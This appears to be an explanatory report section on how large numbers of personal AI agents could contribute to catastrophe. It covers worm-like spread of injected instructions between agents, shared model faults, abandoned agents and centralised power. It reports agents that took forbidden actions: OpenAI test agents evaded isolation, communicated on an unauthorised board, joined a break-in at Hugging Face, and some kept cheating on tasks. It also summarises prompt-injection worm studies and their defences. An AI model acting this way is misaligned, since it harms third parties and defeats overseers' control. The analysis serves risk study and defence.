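A bank that judges agents one at a time can miss a danger that comes from how many there are. A catastrophe is harm so widespread that refunds, insurance and lawsuits can't make up for it. Nobody has yet reported one involving personal agents. Arguments that these agents could contribute to a catastrophe draw on events in real use, laboratory results, and reasoning about what would happen if many more people had agents.

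### Spread from agent to agent

A harmful instruction can spread if the agents that receive it pass it on in messages, shared documents or recommended skills. Suppose that each affected agent reaches *k* others, and that each of those becomes affected with probability *p*. The average number of new cases per affected agent is

R = k × p

If *k* is 10 and *p* is 0.05, R is 0.5. Each round produces half as many new cases as the one before, and an outbreak that starts with one agent affects two on average, including the first. If *p* is 0.15, R is 1.5. An outbreak that starts with one agent then produces an average of about 58 new cases in the tenth round (1.5¹⁰), for a total of about 171. Chance matters while the numbers are small, so even with R at 1.5, an outbreak from a single agent has a 37% chance of dying out by itself.

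Protecting a share *v* of agents reduces R to R(1 − v), so growth stops once

v > 1 − 1/R

When R is 1.5, that means protecting just over a third of agents. When R is 4.2, it means protecting 76%.

Decentralisation changes how long it takes to reach that share, because a company can update all its agents at once, while people who host their own agents each install a fix in their own time. The table starts with one affected agent and an R of 1.5. It assumes that the fix works and that each affected agent passes the instruction on for only one round.

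| How agents get the fix | Agents affected in total |
|---|---|
| A company updates all of them after the third round | 8 |
| 5% of the remaining owners install it each round | 44 |
| 2% of the remaining owners install it each round | About 840 |

The outbreak grows until a third of owners have the fix, which takes eight rounds at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one. People who host their own agents also benefit when other people's agents are fixed. If company agents made up 40% of everyone's contacts and the company fixed them all, R would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 even if no self-hosted agents were fixed.

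Whether a central fix comes in time depends on how long each round of spread takes. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), the spread depended on agents' scheduled background checks. If each round takes half an hour, ten rounds take five hours, and a repair within a day, like Meta's in September, would come too late. If the instruction travels in documents that people send one another, ten rounds could take weeks.

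### What the laboratory measurements leave open

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested how a worm spreads between OpenClaw agents in 2,250 trials on an isolated network. Between 40% and 84% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers assumed that each agent had five contacts per round, which would put R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, between 2.0 and 4.2. They expect slower spread in real use, where agents receive many other messages and people may notice something odd.

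*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R directly in simulations with 30 agents. The agents had separate owners and private memories, and were connected only by the documents their users exchanged. Each early case caused 1.3 to 2.1 more on average, and the instruction reached between 60% and 100% of the agents. More than half of the affected agents affected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 cases.

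Checking the most widely shared documents might therefore work better than protecting agents at random. Resetting one agent's memory would not end an outbreak, because the next document could affect it again. The main version of the attack also needed an outside service that the attacker kept running, so a host could have interrupted the attack by shutting down that service.

Effective protection already exists, but owners may not use it. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the spread in every test by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, yet none of the 50 real configurations they found on GitHub had it switched on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but the sandbox is off by default, so many other owners have probably left it off.

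A written warning is easier to add. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which a one-paragraph warning cut the spread of ideas between agents to near zero. In *AgentWorm*, however, the strongest warning only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%, so R would still be 1.85 with five contacts.

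The weakest premise is that R stays above 1 outside the laboratory for long enough to matter. The observed evidence consists mostly of attempts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts in 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers, but the count doesn't show that agents obeyed them or passed them on. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged during the company's training exercises, with no effect seen outside the simulations. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning in October that agents might be months away from copying themselves across household devices. Anthropic studies its own models closely, but the warning is still a forecast.

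Even a large outbreak need not be a catastrophe. If a million agents each cost their owner $50, the total is $50 million, which banks and insurers could absorb. The instruction would do much more harm only if it reached agents with dangerous powers or made many agents act against the same target at once.

### One fault in many agents

Every agent that runs a faulty model already has the fault, so it doesn't need to spread from one agent to another. The danger is that the agents can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a million agents read a false report that a bank is failing, and each moves $5,000 of its owner's savings out of the bank. The bank loses $5 billion within an hour. If only one agent in a hundred had acted on the report, the bank would have lost $50 million and could probably have carried on.

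Bank runs can happen without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Agents could make a run faster and start one on weaker grounds. But they would need to be able to move money without asking their users, and the largest US banks currently forbid outside agents to move money at all.

Shared faults have already caused widespread damage in ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to cancel operations. The update spread quickly because CrowdStrike could install it centrally. Meta could repair Muse within a day because it could also install updates centrally.

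The closest observed case among AI agents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 533 agents that were already using an unauthorised message board before the attack began. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack.

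These agents did not answer to owners, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. They had also read one another's messages, so their agreement can't be attributed to a shared model alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

A laboratory experiment helps explain how so many agents could join an activity that few would have started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 kinds of task, using four model set-ups. The agents took prohibited actions in at most 5% of ordinary tasks. When they had to continue work that another model had taken in an unsafe direction, the figure rose to between 40% and 95%.

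Outbreaks can therefore be large even if first failures are rare. If training made first failures half as common, there would be half as many outbreaks, but each could be just as large. Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe work themselves and point out that they did not demonstrate unsafe behaviour spreading along a chain of agents.

The argument from shared faults still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Its least certain step is the claim that one fault would cause serious harm in most agents before anyone noticed, even though their memories, instructions and permissions differ. People would soon notice a fault that appeared on every page. A fault that appeared only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed for longer, but it would cause widespread harm only if those circumstances affected many owners at the same time.

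### Agents without an attentive owner

An agent may keep running after its owner loses interest in it, forgets about it, falls ill or dies. Suppose a million people use agents, 2% of them abandon theirs each month, and new owners take their place. If each abandoned agent runs for another year, there will eventually be 240,000 abandoned agents running at any time (20,000 × 12). If their permissions expire after a month, there will be 20,000.

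Most abandoned agents would do little harm by themselves, but they could make other dangers harder to control. Nobody installs these agents' updates, reads their warnings or notices when they start behaving differently. If each infected agent would otherwise infect an average of 4.2 others (R = 4.2) and a quarter of agents are abandoned, an outbreak can keep growing even if every attentive owner installs a fix.

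The observed cases lasted days. The operator of MJ Rathbun left it running for six days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh, and two agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues kept replying to each other for at least nine days. To last a year, an agent needs a working computer, valid credentials and somebody to pay for its model, which may be the weakest point in this argument. Cancelling a bank card would stop many agents. An agent that uses a local open-weight model has no model bill, so it could last as long as the computer stays on.

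Even then it might not do much, since the agents in that trial seldom acted without prompting. That is reassuring about the software of early 2026, but less so about later models. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some kept trying to cheat long after they had found a correct answer. The model behind most of the attack was not meant for release, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

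Software can also lack a responsible owner by design. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that ran entirely on a local open-weight model. The worm spread across a realistic test network, and no outside model provider could monitor it or switch it off. This is laboratory evidence about malicious software, and a forgotten personal agent would not normally try to copy itself.

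### Misuse that no single provider sees

A model provider can look for signs of a planned attack across millions of accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company found users' intentions hard to judge and erred on the side of caution because missing a real attempt could be so serious. This protects the public, but it probably also stops some legitimate researchers.

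Anthropic also told the Associated Press (2026) that it had shared information with governments and other companies, and that it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. It needs their help because it can't see what people ask a competitor's model. A user can also switch between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If someone runs a model at home, no provider sees the requests.

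The reports are evidence that a central provider can catch some misuse, but they don't show how much it misses, since Anthropic could block only the activity it identified. The reports alone also don't show that more self-hosted agents would make a catastrophe more likely. A person planning a biological attack has little use for an agent that remembers personal details, and could run an open-weight model without one. The danger depends mainly on what open-weight models can do and on how hard the physical steps are. Personal agents may add to the danger by making it easier to keep a model working unattended, but nobody has measured how much.

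A provider that runs agents centrally won't necessarily see misuse. Meta has promised a version of Muse with a key only the owner holds, which would prevent Meta from reading the owner's files, whether they belong to a political dissident or contain a plan for an attack.

### A billion agents under one company

Putting all agents under one company would make many of these problems easier to manage, but it would give that company dangerous influence over the agents' users. Suppose the agents handle $1,000 of purchases a year for each of a billion people, and the company steers 1% of that money to sellers it favours. It would redirect $10 billion a year, but only $10 from each person, which few would notice. The company could influence news, job applications or letters to officials in the same way. A government could order it to do so, and an attacker who took over its systems could do so directly.

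No company has a billion personal agents yet, and there is no evidence that any company has used such agents to take political or economic control. The argument therefore rests on reasoning, and its most doubtful premise is that a company could use such power for long without employees, rivals, courts or customers stopping it. Outside scrutiny is one of the main safeguards. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting independent accountability and called for mandatory independent audits of AI. Blumenthal was promoting his own bill, but a company that can choose its own inspectors does have an obvious advantage over them.

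Supporters of decentralised agents argue that many separate failures are safer than one enormous one. Suppose one company serves a billion people and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms them all. That averages 10 million people harmed a year. If 1,000 smaller suppliers serve a million people each and are twice as likely to fail, the average rises to 20 million. But if they fail independently, there is almost no chance that even a tenth of the billion will be harmed in the same year. Decentralisation could therefore harm more people on average and still make a catastrophe less likely.

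That conclusion depends on the suppliers being truly independent. If each of the 1,000 uses one of three equally popular models, a fault in one model could affect about 333 million people.

Using different harnesses doesn't necessarily stop an outbreak. Zha and Wang observed an attack spread through three successive steps between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues had to adapt their attack to Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw. If agents had five contacts each, split evenly between the two programs, and the attacker had prepared for both, R would be 3.7 rather than the roughly 4.6 expected if they all used OpenClaw, which is still far too high to stop the outbreak from growing.

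Spreading agents among many owners does not always spread power either. Moltbook's early owners had an average of 88 agents each. Someone with enough money could run thousands, and if websites treated each one as a separate person, that owner could have more influence than before.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of central operation, because one company ran all the agents. Central operation did not stop about 1,200 agents from communicating, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, or stop about 700 of them from joining an attack on another company. Afterwards, it let OpenAI stop the tests and lock away the model, and let outside investigators read more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts, according to METR.

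OpenAI could have acted earlier. One of its teams noticed the unauthorised communication in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in July did not understand how important that communication was. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running on these tests. The company also set the dates that the outside investigators could cover, though the two sides agreed on the questions. Central control gave OpenAI the power to intervene and to let others investigate, but nothing forced it to use that power in time.

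If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 people, nobody could have stopped them all at once or collected all their transcripts. The agents might also have taken longer to find one another, since they first communicated through a system that all of OpenAI's test machines shared. Separate owners can also connect their agents through a shared system, as they did on Moltbook, but its operator may then be the only one who can see what the agents are doing together.

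An audit law like the one Blumenthal proposes could require a company to open its records after such an incident. A million home agents would have no central records to open, so auditors might learn more by testing the few models that most of them share.
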